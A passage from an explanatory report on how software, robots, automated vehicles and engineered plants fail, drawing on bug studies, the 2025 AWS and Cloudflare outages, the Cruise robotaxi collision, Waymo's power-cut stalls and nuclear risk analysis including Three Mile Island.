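The way people write programs may help explain why failures become rarer so quickly as the number of conditions rises. A program chooses what to do next at branches, such as "if the pressure is below 10, open the valve". Kuhn and colleagues counted the variables in 7,685 branches of avionics software from two aircraft models. Of these branches, 74.1% tested a single variable, 19.6% two, 4.5% three and 1.2% four, although one branch tested 19. If bugs are spread evenly over branches, new code should contain mostly one-condition bugs. The bugs from the NASA database, which was still in development, had nearly the same distribution as the branches.

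Testing then removes the easy-to-find faults first. Kacker and Kuhn (2016), in *Estimating t-way Fault Profile Evolution During Testing*, model this using the distribution of conditions in branches and the proportion of combinations of each size that tests have covered. They report that the model closely reproduces the observed fault distributions.

A simplified calculation shows how the mechanism works. Suppose each input takes one of ten values at random in every test, and a bug appears only when t particular inputs each have one particular value. A single test triggers the bug with probability 1/10^t, so the chance that it is still undiscovered after N tests is

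(1 − 1/10^t)^N

Now take 1,000 bugs distributed like the avionics branches, which gives 741 that need one condition, 196 that need two, 45 that need three and 12 that need four. (The handful that need more make no difference here.)

| Bugs remaining | One condition | Two | Three | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before testing | 741 | 196 | 45 | 12 |
| After 100 tests | 0 | 72 | 41 | 12 |
| After 1,000 tests | 0 | 0 | 17 | 11 |

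After 1,000 tests, only 28 of the 994 bugs are left, and each needs at least three conditions to cause a failure. Adding spares to the 100-part system changed its mix of failures in the same way.

Use by the public should have the same effect as testing. Kuhn raises this idea as a question in *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement*, which gives the number of users beside each curve. The share of one-condition failures generally falls as the number of users rises: 68% for the NASA database (tens of testers), 66% for the medical devices (hundreds of users), 42% for the server and 29% for the browser (tens of millions), and 17% for the network software (hundreds of millions). The pattern fits the model well, but it rests on five data sets that differ in many other ways, and the browser and server bugs came from early releases that far fewer people had used.

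Release alone does not seem to remove simple bugs. The medical devices were finished products, yet their failures were easier to trigger than those of the unfinished browser and server. A device with a few hundred users may not have run often enough for anyone to find its simple bugs.

### Bugs that appear once in 5,000 years

The number of conditions needed to trigger a bug is only a rough guide to how often it causes trouble. A bug that crashes a program on 29 February needs one condition, but the program will run for years without a problem. To find out how often bugs appear, a researcher needs to know how long the software has run. Jones (2020), in *What do we know about software reliability?*, complains that most data sets have no measure of usage and that the reported faults in them "just magically appear". He names a 1984 paper by Edward Adams of IBM as one of the few exceptions. IBM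 charged customers by machine usage, so it knew how much they had used its products.

In *Optimizing Preventive Service of Software Products*, Adams estimated how often individual bugs in IBM's large software products caused problems. About a third of the bugs were so rare that each would appear on a given machine about once in 5,000 years. IBM knew of them only because thousands of machines were running the same code. Roughly 2% of the bugs appeared every few years or more often on each machine. One bug that appears every five years causes as many failures as a thousand bugs that each appear every 5,000 years, so this small group caused a large part of the trouble that customers noticed.

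Adams concluded that most of the benefit of fixing bugs in advance comes from removing the few frequent ones, which customers find early in a product's life. A fix can also introduce a new mistake, so once the code has been in use for hundreds of months in total, a typical customer does better to wait for a bug to appear than to install a fix for every bug others have found.

Long use also determines which bugs are left. Suppose a bug causes λ failures per hour on average, and developers fix it correctly the first time it appears. The chance that it is still present after T hours is e^(−λT), so its expected contribution to the failure rate at that point is

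λ × e^(−λT)

After T hours of testing, a bug that appears at a rate of λ times per hour adds most to the remaining failure rate when λ equals 1/T. After 10,000 hours, a bug that appears once in 1,000 hours has only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of remaining undetected. A bug that appears once in a million hours is almost certainly still there but rarely causes a failure. Most of the remaining failures therefore come from bugs that appear about once in 10,000 hours, which is about as long as the system has been tested. In large systems the measured failure rate falls roughly in proportion to 1/T, so a team that wants 10,000 hours between failures has to test for about that long.

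Bugs that survive testing also tend to be difficult to reproduce. *Why Do Computers Stop and What Can Be Done About It?* (Gray, 1985) analysed failures of computers from Tandem, which sold machines with duplicate hardware to customers such as banks. The duplication worked well enough that the two major causes of failure had become software and administration (people operating, configuring and maintaining the machines). Gray observed that faults in production software are often transient, so the same operation succeeds when the machine retries it. In one sample of 132 software faults, all but one were transient. Such bugs are nicknamed "Heisenbugs", after the physicist Werner Heisenberg, because they tend to vanish when somebody looks for them.

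A transient bug usually has complex causes, because it depends on timing or on an unusual internal state, but systems can easily survive it. Tandem ran important programs in pairs, and when the first failed, the second took over from the last saved state. The second program had the same bug but rarely ran with exactly the same timing.

Gray's findings seem to contradict the later studies. Yuan and colleagues found that 74% of the failures they studied were certain to occur given the right events in the right order, and Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo concluded that it isn't safe to assume that failures in released products always come from rare combinations. The difference is probably due partly to the products, since Tandem's software was unusually mature, and partly to the records. Yuan and colleagues included only failures that developers had confirmed and resolved, which is much harder to do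 when a failure never recurs.

### Counting bugs and counting failures

An issue tracker lists most bugs only once, however many people they affect. For example, a program might crash 9,990 times in a year because of one simple bug and ten times because of ten complex ones. Ten of the eleven bugs on the tracker would then be complex, but the simple one would have caused 99.9% of the crashes.

Studies of bug trackers probably understate how common simple failures are in daily use, because the events they miss are mostly simple. A user who restarts a crashed program and carries on doesn't file a report. Yuan and colleagues say wrong settings are often trivial mistakes, but they left out the discussion forums where users report them. They also excluded duplicate reports, as most such studies do, but there were only ten, so this barely changes their results.

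Some biases work in the opposite direction. Developers may close reports of failures they can't reproduce, and these failures are more likely to be complicated. Bug lists may also miss organised behaviour. If a program seemed to act purposefully, for example by copying files to an outside address, its users would probably treat it as a break-in and call a security team, and the case might never be recorded as a bug. The absence of organised behaviour from the symptom table is good evidence about databases and file systems, but weaker evidence about software in general.

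### Amazon, October 2025

Companies investigate large outages more thoroughly than ordinary bugs and often publish the results. One of the largest outages of recent years began late in the evening of 19 October 2025, Pacific time, at Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing to other companies. According to Amazon's summary, it started in the Northern Virginia region with DynamoDB, a database service on which many other AWS services depend.

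Programs find DynamoDB by looking up its name in DNS, the internet's address book. Amazon uses two kinds of program to keep the entry up to date. A planner regularly writes a new list of addresses, and three independent copies of an enactor put the latest list into effect.

That evening one enactor was running unusually slowly. It had checked that its list was newer than the one in force, but before it reached DynamoDB's entry, a second enactor applied a much newer list and began to delete old ones. Relying on its outdated check, the slow enactor overwrote the new list with its old one. The second enactor's clean-up then deleted that old list because it was many generations out of date. This removed every address for DynamoDB in the region and left the records in an inconsistent state that no enactor could repair, so engineers had to restore the entry by hand.

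The fault was a single bug, but triggering it took a long delay, a newer list and a clean-up at the wrong moment. These events were harmful only because of their order, as in most of the failures that Yuan and colleagues examined. The extra enactors, included for safety, made the conflict possible. The immediate result was a simple wrong output, an empty entry in an address book.

DynamoDB was reachable again after less than three hours, but the rest of the recovery took until the following afternoon. EC2, Amazon's service for renting virtual machines, keeps a temporary lease on each physical server and needs DynamoDB to renew it. While DynamoDB was unreachable, the leases gradually expired. When DynamoDB came back, the program that manages the leases tried to renew them all, but there were so many that leases expired again before it could finish, and each expired lease went back into the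 queue. Amazon describes this as "congestive collapse".

The engineers had no established procedure for this situation. They eventually limited the incoming work and restarted the machines managing the leases, which emptied the queues. But a backlog of network settings had also built up, so new virtual machines started without a working connection. Healthy equipment then failed automatic health checks, which took it out of service and then put it back. Customers could not launch virtual machines normally until about 14 hours after the first error.

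### Overloads that outlast their trigger

EC2 was still overloaded after the original problem had gone. This is called a metastable failure, in which a temporary trigger overloads a system and the overload then sustains itself. The usual cause is a feature that helps in normal conditions, such as automatic retries.

Suppose a server can handle 1,000 requests a second and normally receives 800. If a request gets no answer within a few seconds, the user's program sends it once more. One day a network fault stops the server for half a minute. Requests time out and are sent again, so the server now receives 800 new requests and 800 retries every second, which is 600 more than it can handle. The queue grows until every request waits longer than the time limit. The server then spends its full capacity on requests that the users' programs have already abandoned, so those programs keep retrying and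 the overload continues even after the network is repaired.

If each request can generate r retries, the overload can sustain itself when

normal load × (1 + r) > capacity

With one retry, this server is at risk whenever its normal load is above 500 requests a second. At 400, the same network fault would cause at most 800 requests a second, and the queue would drain on its own. At 800, the operators have to switch off the retries or turn away users until fewer than 500 new requests arrive each second. These recoveries are slow partly because it is hard to decide to turn away users of a service that is already failing, and partly because the engineers may spend hours looking for a cause that no longer exists.

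An earlier AWS outage, in 2011, followed a similar course. Yuan and colleagues recount that a configuration change sent heavy traffic over a secondary network that couldn't carry it, and storage nodes began to fail. Nodes that couldn't find space elsewhere kept searching with too little delay between attempts, which created more traffic. For *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (2022), Huang and colleagues collected 22 metastable failures from 11 organisations, and they attributed at least four of 15 major AWS outages over a decade to such failures.

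As in the warehouse jam, a trivial trigger can cause damage that spreads for hours through thousands of machines, while each machine only repeats one simple action, such as resending a request.

### Cloudflare, November 2025

A month after the AWS outage, on 18 November 2025, many websites that rely on Cloudflare began to return error pages. In its report, Cloudflare traced the errors to a change in the permissions of one of its databases. A program queried that database every few minutes to build a file for detecting bots (automated visitors). The query didn't specify which part of the database to read. Once the new permissions made another part visible, the query returned duplicate rows, and the file became much larger.

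Cloudflare copies this file to machines across its network within minutes, because bots change their behaviour quickly. The software that reads it had a limit of 200 entries, far above the 60 or so in normal use. The new file exceeded the limit, and the code signalled an error. Its programmers had written the next step as though an error were impossible, so the program stopped. Machines all over the network had received the same file, so this was a common-cause failure. It also closely fits the pattern Yuan and colleagues found in 92% of catastrophic failures, in which the error handling turns a harmless error into an outage.

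Recovery was slow for a different reason than at Amazon. The engineers at first suspected an attack, because the network kept failing and recovering, which software broken by an internal mistake doesn't usually do. The permission change was reaching the database's machines gradually, so every five minutes the query produced either a good file or a bad one, depending on which machine it ran on. By coincidence, Cloudflare's status page, which runs on another company's equipment, went down at about the same time and strengthened their suspicion. Once the engineers identified the bad file, they stopped distributing it, replaced it with an older version and restarted the affected software. Most traffic was flowing again about three hours after the outage began, and all systems were back to normal after nearly six.

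A database query that ran on a timer caused the on-and-off pattern, which experienced engineers suspected was the work of an attacker. On 5 December, another Cloudflare outage affected roughly 28% of its web traffic for about 25 minutes. Engineers had switched off an internal testing tool, which made the software run code that had contained a mistake for years but had never run under those conditions.

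## How do robots and automated vehicles fail?

Robot failures are harder to study than database failures because there are far fewer robots, their owners seldom publish repair logs, and nobody can rerun a fall exactly as it happened. Robots also fail because of worn gears, flat batteries and slippery floors, in addition to the bugs that all software has. Some of the most careful counts of robot failures are two decades old and cover machines that could do very little on their own.

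### Search and military robots

*How UGVs physically fail in the field* (Carlson and Murphy, 2005) combines ten studies of unmanned ground vehicles, robots that search collapsed buildings or do military work. One study covered the rescue effort at the World Trade Center, and another followed 13 robots through two years of regular use.

On average, the robots failed every 6 to 20 hours. If failures occur at a constant rate, a robot with an average of M hours between failures completes a mission of t hours without one with probability

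e^(−t/M)

A four-hour search would therefore finish without a failure 51% of the time if M is 6, and 82% of the time if M is 20. Part of this range arises because the figure depends on what counts as a failure, as Carlson (2004) notes in *Analysis of How Mobile Robots Fail in the Field*.

The part that failed most often differed between studies. Effectors, the parts that move the robot or act on its surroundings, caused half the failures in one study, while the control system accounted for 54% in another. The ranking also changed as more data was collected. *Reliability analysis of mobile robots* (Carlson and Murphy, 2003) used two years of records from 13 robots, which failed every 8 hours on average. The platform itself caused 42% of the field robots' failures and the control system 29%. *Follow-up analysis of mobile robot failures* (Carlson, Murphy and Nelson, 2004) used three years of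 records from 15 robots and found an average of 24 hours between failures. The control system was now the most common source of failure, at 32%, and the robots were still fit for use only 54% of the time.

When these robots failed, they mostly stopped working. Carlson reports that in one study, 94% of the failures suspended the robot's task until somebody repaired it. The operators' errors were simple too. Slips, in which a person means to do the right thing but does it wrongly, were more common than mistakes, in which the plan itself is wrong.

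These figures fit the claim about simple failures well, but they are a weak test of it. People steered most of these robots by remote control, so errors in carrying out a robot's own plans could rarely occur.

### The DARPA Robotics Challenge

The robots at the DARPA Robotics Challenge had somewhat more independence. DARPA, the US military's research agency, set up the contest after the Fukushima accident, where robots had helped little. In the final in California in June 2015, each robot had an hour to drive a small vehicle, get out, open a door, turn a valve, cut a hole in a wall, do a surprise task, cross rubble and climb stairs. The operators could not see the course directly, and DARPA deliberately interrupted their connection to the robots during the indoor tasks.

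*The DARPA Robotics Challenge Finals* (Spenko, Buerger and Iagnemma, 2018) collects the organisers' results and many of the teams' reports. The 23 teams had two runs each, and their robots fell 26 times, or slightly more than once in every two runs. Only one robot, Tartan Rescue's CHIMP, got up again without human help. Three teams completed all eight tasks and four completed none. Seven teams used the same humanoid robot, Atlas, and their scores ranged from zero to eight, so much of the difference must have come from the software and the operators.

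IEEE Spectrum's *DARPA Robotics Challenge* describes one Atlas that fell while getting out of the vehicle and leaked hydraulic fluid, and another robot that was taken off the course on a stretcher. Atlas robots often fell stiffly, with their legs in the air and their joints not moving.

Nobody has published a complete count, by cause, of the robots' falls at the DARPA Robotics Challenge. *What Happened at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, and Why?*, by Atkeson, Babu and colleagues, comes closest, drawing on videos and on reports that teams volunteered. All of the top six teams made a major operator error that led to a fall, a long delay, a restart or a failed task. The robots often pushed or pulled themselves over while walking or handling an object, but seldom fell because something else pushed them.

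Small differences from the practice course caused trouble. One team had problems because the drill bit was slightly longer than the one it had practised with. Another team's robot fell as it came off the rubble because its estimate of the ground's height was off by four centimetres.

One team, from the Florida research institute IHMC, listed every problem that might have cost it second place. There were 19. Grouped by the cause the team gave, they look like this:

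| Cause | Problems |
|---|---|
| Machine error, such as not recognising an obstacle | 7 |
| Damage from an earlier fall (one case uncertain) | 4 |
| Operator error | 3 |
| Operator and machine both wrong or unsure | 3 |
| Unexpectedly stiff door latch | 1 |
| Unnoticed approach to the limit of balance | 1 |

Only two of the 19 ended in a fall, so a count of falls would have missed nearly all of them. In most of the other 17, the operator noticed in time, often because the software had displayed a warning or a preview of the planned movement.

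The list also shows how one failure can cause others. The first fall damaged the robot's sensors and other hardware, which caused at least three further problems over the two days. IHMC had 3,300 automated tests for the individual parts of its two million lines of code, but Atkeson and colleagues report that an undetected bug contributed to a fall on the stairs.

None of these accounts describes anything like organised wrong behaviour. The robots had little opportunity for it, because people chose the tasks and pointed out the objects to handle, and most teams programmed only one plan for each task. When a plan went wrong, an operator usually had to notice and take over.

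### Humanoids ten years later

Humanoid robots have improved greatly since 2015, but their makers publish few failure statistics, so public events remain a useful source of evidence. In April 2025, 21 humanoids and their engineers entered a half-marathon in Beijing alongside human runners. Six of the robots finished. The winner, Tiangong Ultra, took about two hours and 40 minutes, fell once and needed three battery changes. Reuters reported that one robot fell at the starting line and lay there for several minutes, and that another ran into a railing after a few metres and knocked over its operator.

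A race is a narrow test, and the entrants ranged from serious research machines to little more than demonstrations. The visible failures were still falls, collisions and robots that could not continue, but the robots were faster. Most robots in the 2015 contest moved so slowly that they could stop at almost any moment without losing their balance, which a running robot cannot do.

### Bugs in driving software

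An automated car has to detect other road users, predict their movements, choose a path and follow it, usually with nobody at the wheel. In *A Comprehensive Study of Autonomous Vehicle Bugs*, Garcia, Feng and colleagues (2020) examined 16,851 code changes in two open-source driving programs, Autoware and Baidu's Apollo. They identified 499 bugs and sorted them into 13 root causes and 20 symptoms.

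The two most common types of cause, incorrectly implemented algorithms and wrong settings, were ordinary ones. Some of the resulting symptoms can occur in any program, such as software crashes, freezes and build failures. Others affected the driving itself, including the car's speed, lane position, trajectory, and where it stopped or parked.

Bugs of the second kind can misdirect a machine without jamming it. If a program makes a simple error in calculating where the lane is, the steering can still work perfectly and take the car smoothly to the wrong place. Code repositories do not show how often this happens on the road, because developers find many bugs before a car runs the program.

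Automated vehicles in commercial service have made the same kind of mistake repeatedly. In December 2025, Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, recalled its software because its cars had driven past stopped school buses when they should have waited. The cars drove on as they would have past any other obstacle, without swerving or freezing.

### The Cruise collision of October 2023

The best-documented case of a vehicle driving competently after a wrong judgement is a collision involving a robotaxi from Cruise, which General Motors mostly owned. The law firm Quinn Emanuel investigated the collision and its aftermath for both companies' boards. It published its report in January 2024, with a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent.

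On the evening of 2 October 2023, an empty self-driving Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver were waiting side by side at a red light in San Francisco. The light turned green and both set off. A pedestrian crossing against her signal passed through the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the Nissan's. The Nissan hit her and threw her into the path of the Cruise car. The Nissan's driver fled.

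The Cruise car began to brake just before it hit her, but it was still travelling at nearly 19 miles an hour. It ran over her and stopped with her underneath. Up to this point, the first driver's collision explains most of what happened, and the automated car had behaved as a person would expect. The accident would have ended there if the car had stayed still.

The software had to classify the collision to determine what the car would do next. The car had struck the pedestrian with its front, but the software classified it as a side impact. Cruise had programmed its cars to leave the traffic lane after a minor side impact, so that they would not block the road or cause a second crash.

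The car therefore started to pull over. It accelerated to about 7 miles an hour and dragged the pedestrian some 20 feet (six metres). One of its side cameras had her feet and lower legs in view the whole time. The software briefly detected the legs but never identified them as part of a person or tracked them. The car stopped for good only when its diagnostics detected a mismatch in its wheel speeds and treated this as a mechanical problem. The pedestrian survived with serious injuries.

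No component broke during the manoeuvre. The motor, brakes and steering worked as the software commanded, and the software followed its rule for a side impact. A human driver would know that a person who was in front of the car a moment earlier must still be nearby. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have realised something serious had happened and would not have driven on without checking.

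The case is mixed by the measures set out earlier in this report. It took an unusual combination of events to put a person under the car, but one wrong classification was then enough to make the car start dragging her. The car already had a complete routine for pulling over and only had to select it at the wrong time, so the result was a short, coherent series of actions that served a purpose Cruise's engineers had chosen.

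California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, and in November the company recalled the software in 950 cars. The new version keeps the car stationary in such a situation. In its recall filing, Cruise estimated that the old software would cause a similar collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Test driving alone would have been a slow way to find the problem, as it is for most rare road situations.

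### When stopping is safe

The Cruise car would have done less harm if it had stayed where it was. Fail-stop design is usually based on the assumption that a machine does less harm by stopping than by continuing, and the 2015 robot contest provided good evidence for this.

One of the Atlas teams, a joint effort by Worcester Polytechnic Institute and Carnegie Mellon University, based its strategy on stopping the robot before it failed. *NO FALLS, NO RESETS* (Atkeson, Babu and colleagues, 2015) describes a controller that checks for signs of an approaching failure, halts the current action and lets a human supervisor step in. The main sign is the capture point, roughly the spot on the ground where the robot would have to put its foot to come to rest. The team adjusted this point for outside forces, such as the push from a wall when the robot presses on it.

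Some signals warned of a fall better than others. A robot's centre of mass moves too late to give much warning, because its position does not show how fast it is moving. The centre of pressure under the feet was noisy and raised too many false alarms. When the robot nearly pushed itself over during the drilling task, the adjusted capture point moved towards the edge of the safe area, so the controller froze the robot. The operator then moved it back. During a rehearsal, the padded cage around the robot's head caught on a door frame. The software detected a sideways force and kept both feet on the ground instead of taking the next step.

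The robot did not fall or need physical rescue in either of its official runs, but avoiding these failures slowed it down. It finished its first run only about 30 seconds before the one-hour limit.

Atkeson and colleagues say that, as they understand it, CHIMP lost contact with its operators during the driving task and crashed the vehicle. They point out that the robot could easily have stopped by itself, or even driven the rest of the short course without help. A robot that depends on human instructions needs a rule for what to do when the instructions stop, and continuing with the last command is a poor rule for a moving vehicle.

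Stopping worked for the Atlas robot because it was stable when it stood still, nothing was about to hit it, and an operator was watching. If one of those conditions is missing, a stop can be as dangerous as the original fault. A robot that freezes halfway through a fast stride falls over. A car that stops on a railway crossing or in a fast lane leaves its passengers in danger, which is why Cruise had a pull-over routine. An industrial arm that stops while pressing somebody against a wall keeps pressing unless it also releases its force.

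Another condition is easy to overlook when engineers test one machine at a time: the other machines must not all stop too.

### Waymo in the San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation contributed to a power cut that affected about 130,000 customers in San Francisco. Traffic lights went dark over much of the city. Waymo's robotaxis stood still at junctions, some with their hazard lights on, and other drivers had to drive around them. Waymo suspended its service that evening and resumed it the next day.

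According to Waymo's account of the outage, its cars treat a junction with dark traffic lights as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. But when a car's confidence in a decision is low, it may send a request for a remote employee to confirm it. So many cars sent requests at the same time that a backlog formed, and some of them waited long enough to add to the congestion.

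A made-up example shows how a small rate of requests can paralyse a fleet. Suppose 600 cars are on the road and each meets a dark signal every two minutes. They handle 95% of these junctions alone and ask for help at the remaining 5%, which comes to 15 requests a minute. If the staff can answer only five a minute, the queue grows. Cars that are waiting do not send new requests, so the queue levels off once only 200 cars are still moving:

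200 cars × 0.5 signals a minute × 0.05 = 5 requests a minute

The other 400 cars are then stopped at junctions, each waiting about 80 minutes for an answer. Doubling the staff would cut the number of waiting cars to 200 and the wait to 20 minutes. Halving the rate of requests would also leave 200 cars waiting, but each would wait 40 minutes. On an ordinary day, when perhaps one car in the fleet meets a broken signal, the original five answers a minute would be more than enough.

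The power cut was a common cause, and each car responded to it simply and cautiously. The harm came from hundreds of cars in one city making the same decision, and it did not require any of them to break down. A tester would have found nothing to flag in the behaviour of any one car alone on the street. Human drivers also slow down and hesitate at dark junctions, but these cars were all waiting for permission from the same office.

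Waymo said afterwards that it would give its cars more information about regional power cuts so they could cross such junctions more decisively. This reduces the number of stops but relies more on the car's own assessment of the junction. Cruise's fix, by contrast, made its cars stay still more often. Both changes make sense because the right response depends on what is around the car, and a car that gets this wrong can fail by moving or by stopping.

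### Failures that never reach the records

Most of what is known about these machines comes from visible events. IHMC's list is unusual because it includes the problems that operators caught, more than eight for every fall. If other operators are as good at catching errors, accident records mainly show the errors they missed, and may be a poor guide to how the machines would behave unsupervised.

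Human supervisors prevent some of a robot's errors from becoming accidents, so its accident rate can rise when a company reduces supervision, even if the software has not changed. Suppose a robot makes 20 errors a month and its operator catches 18, leaving two accidents. If one operator then has to watch several robots and catches only 14 of this robot's errors, its accidents triple to six. Remote assistance hides errors in a similar way, because accident statistics don't record the times when a car makes a good request for help and gets a quick answer.

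As with crashed programs, most unreported failures are probably simple. A warehouse, for example, has little reason to publish how often its robots get stuck. Near misses are more varied, and some may be the early steps of longer, more complicated accidents that a person interrupted.

Companies also have reasons to say less about their worst cases. Cruise's first crash reports to the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, did not mention that its car had dragged the pedestrian, so anyone relying on them would have recorded an unlucky collision after which the car braked and stopped. In 2024, Cruise agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty over the omission. California's regulator said it had learned of the dragging from another agency. Quinn Emanuel found that Cruise employees had tried to show officials the full video but had internet trouble, and then did not describe what the video showed.

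## When do rare multi-step failures carry most of the risk?

To take account of damage as well as frequency, risk analysts multiply each failure's yearly probability p by the loss L it would cause, and add up the results:

expected loss = p₁ × L₁ + p₂ × L₂ + p₃ × L₃ + …

Suppose a factory has a fault that occurs once a year and costs $10,000 each time. A longer sequence of failures has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing an explosion that would cost $1 billion. The fault adds $10,000 a year to the expected loss and the explosion adds $100,000, so the explosion accounts for about 91% of the risk even though the fault happens 10,000 times as often.

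After 30 years, the factory's records would list about 30 of the small faults and, with 99.7% probability, no explosions. The chance of at least one explosion would not reach 50% for nearly 7,000 years.

The 91% depends on a probability that the factory can't measure. If the true figure is 1 in 100,000, the explosion makes up half of the expected loss, and if it is 1 in a million, 9%. Anyone who claims that rare sequences carry most of the risk needs a source for the probability other than the accident record.

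### Event trees

Probabilistic risk assessment builds the missing figure out of smaller ones. Nobody has seen the whole accident, but pumps and valves fail often enough for analysts to estimate how likely each step is. To combine the steps, they draw an event tree. It starts with an initiating event, such as a broken pipe, and works forwards through the safety systems that should respond, splitting into two branches at each one: the system works or it fails. Each path through the tree is an accident sequence. (Analysts use fault trees to estimate the probability at each branch.)

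In a hypothetical reactor, a cooling pipe breaks once in 1,000 years. The emergency pumps need electric power, which is unavailable one time in 1,000. Even with power, they fail one time in 100. If the core melts, the containment building fails to hold the radioactivity one time in ten.

| After the pipe breaks | Yearly probability | Loss | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power and pumps work | 0.00099 | $10 million | $9,900 |
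| Pumps fail, containment holds | 0.000009 | $1 billion | $9,000 |
| Pumps fail, containment fails | 0.000001 | $100 billion | $100,000 |
| No power, containment holds | 0.0000009 | $1 billion | $900 |
| No power, containment fails | 0.0000001 | $100 billion | $10,000 |

The two paths in which the containment fails follow about one pipe break in 900, yet they make up 85% of the expected loss.

Three systems with two outcomes each would give eight paths, but the tree has only five because the pumps can't run without power and the containment matters little while the core stays cool. Treating power and pump failures as independent would understate the chance of losing both after a pipe break by a factor of 100, giving 1 in 100 million per year instead of 1 in 1 million.

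### The Reactor Safety Study

The method became widely known through the *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). About 60 people, led by Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, spent three years estimating the risk from American nuclear plants. They couldn't measure it because the plants had run for only about 200 reactor-years, with no core melts. That record rules out, with 95% confidence, only melt rates above about 1 in 67 per reactor per year.

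The team traced thousands of accident sequences. The appendix *Accident Definition and Use of Event Trees* (NRC, 1975) explains that most were too improbable to affect the total, and that a few determined the probability of each type of radioactive release. Multi-step failures as a group can therefore carry most of the risk even though nearly every one is negligible on its own.

Human and maintenance errors often contributed more to the failure of a safety system than broken hardware did. In some systems, a single such error was so probable that it contributed more than everything else. So an accident that looked like several hardware faults happening at once could have a much simpler cause.

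Rasmussen's team put the probability of a core melt at 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, or 1 in 200 per year for 100 reactors. They expected most melts to do little harm outside the plant. The most likely melt would cause less than $1 million of damage to other people's property. They put the yearly probability per reactor at about 1 in 100,000 for $150 million of damage, 1 in a million for $1 billion, and 1 in a billion for the worst case, $14 billion.

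Multiplying each loss by its probability gives at most $50 a year for the most likely melt, and $1,500, $1,000 and $14 a year for three increasingly severe accidents. The total is rough because these are four points on a continuous curve. On these estimates, nearly all the expected damage comes from severe accidents short of the very worst, with about 2% from the most common melts and less than 1% from the very worst accident.

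According to the NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study*, an account by the agency's historian Thomas Wellock, an outside review led by the physicist Harold Lewis later praised the method but called some of the calculations "indefensible". It also criticised the summary for hiding how uncertain the probabilities were. The NRC accepted these findings, and the method seemed to have no future until about two months later, when the core of a reactor in Pennsylvania partly melted.

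### What makes long sequences matter

In the simplest case, rare multi-step failures carry most of the risk because designers have already removed the single faults that could do great harm. Rasmussen's team found that a loss of cooling water would melt the core only if the emergency cooling failed too. The main exception was a rupture of the massive steel vessel around the core, which they judged too unlikely to add to the overall risk. Spare parts change the mix of failures in the same way, as the 100-part system showed.

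It also matters how quickly the loss grows as a chain gets longer. If each further step happens with probability q and multiplies the loss by g, the contribution to expected loss changes at each step by a factor of

q × g

When q is 0.1 and g is 20, each extra step doubles the contribution. When g is only 5, each step halves it.

In the 1975 estimates of deaths, larger accidents contribute more to the risk up to a point, then less. An accident that kills at least 100 people was about a third as likely as one that kills at least ten, so it contributes more. One that kills at least 1,000 was a tenth as likely as one that kills at least 100, so the two contribute equally. The worst case, 3,300 deaths, was a tenth as likely again and contributes less, so the longest chain of failures does not necessarily carry the most risk.

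A thousand machines have a thousand times as many common faults and rare accidents as one machine, so the share of risk from each stays the same. But heavy use also exposes common faults, which developers then fix, so rare ones make up more of the remaining risk. A large fleet can also raise the loss from a single event if every machine runs the same software. If each of 10,000 owners has a 1 in 10,000 chance of an accident each year, there will be one accident a year among them on average, even though it is unlikely to happen to any particular owner.

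Hidden faults make coincidences much more likely than they seem. A backup pump spends most of its life switched off, so nobody notices when it breaks. If such a fault arises λ times a year on average and engineers test the pump every T years, the pump is broken for a share of the time of about

λ × T / 2

A pump that breaks once in ten years is out of order about 0.4% of the time if engineers test it monthly, and about 5% of the time if they test it yearly. With two such pumps, switching from monthly to yearly tests makes it about 144 times as likely that both are broken at once, even though each pump breaks no more often.

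### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators of Unit 2 at the Three Mile Island plant stopped. The turbine shut down, and within seconds so did the reactor, as they should have. The core still gave off heat from radioactive decay, and pressure in the cooling circuit rose, so a relief valve opened. It should have closed about ten seconds later, but it stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it.

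A light in the control room went out, and the operators took this to mean that the valve had closed. The light going out showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. Meanwhile, backup pumps had started in order to supply the steam generators, but two valves in their pipes were shut, apparently since a maintenance test two days earlier. The operators found and opened these valves after eight minutes.

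The emergency cooling system came on automatically after about two minutes and began to replace the lost water. The cooling circuit was still losing water, but as its pressure fell, steam formed in parts of it and pushed water up into the pressuriser, a tank connected to the top of the circuit, below the open valve. The operators' instruments showed a high water level in this tank. They had been trained not to let it fill up, so they sharply cut back the emergency cooling.

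After more than an hour, the main cooling pumps were shaking because they were moving a mixture of water and steam. The operators switched them off to protect them, and the top of the core was soon dry. About half of the core melted. A little over two hours after the accident began, someone closed a second valve behind the stuck one, which stopped the leak. The containment building held, and little radioactivity escaped.

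The stuck valve caused the misleading reading, which caused the operators to mistakenly cut back the water. An analyst who treated the two failures as independent, and multiplied the chance of a stuck valve by the chance of a random operator error, would have got a far too low estimate of the chance of both happening.

As the NRC historian notes, the 1975 study had identified small leaks and operator errors as important contributors to the risk of a meltdown. Its estimated rate of 1 melt in 20,000 per reactor per year seems to have been less accurate. With 50 to 70 American reactors running, that rate implied only about a 1% chance of a melt in the three and a half years after publication. The one melt in that period can't refute the estimate, but it makes a higher rate more plausible.

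The accident also exposed a gap in the damage figures, which left out harm to the plant itself. Cleaning up Unit 2 took until 1993 and cost about $1 billion. If every core melt cost its owner that much, the expected loss at the study's estimated melt rate would be $50,000 per reactor per year, about 20 times the expected loss to other people's property. Most of that would come from the most likely kind of melt, which by the study's estimates would do little damage outside the plant. Whether extreme accidents carry most of the risk therefore depends on whether the analyst includes the owner's losses.

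### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

At 12:33 on a spring day, continental Spain and Portugal lost all grid power. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* reports that the outage affected more than 50 million people, some for up to 16 hours. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, set up a panel of 49 experts, which published its 472-page final report in March 2026.

The voltage was too high, which makes the case unusual. Generators, power lines and some other equipment exchange reactive power, which flows back and forth without doing useful work but affects the voltage. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage, while a lightly loaded power line raises it.

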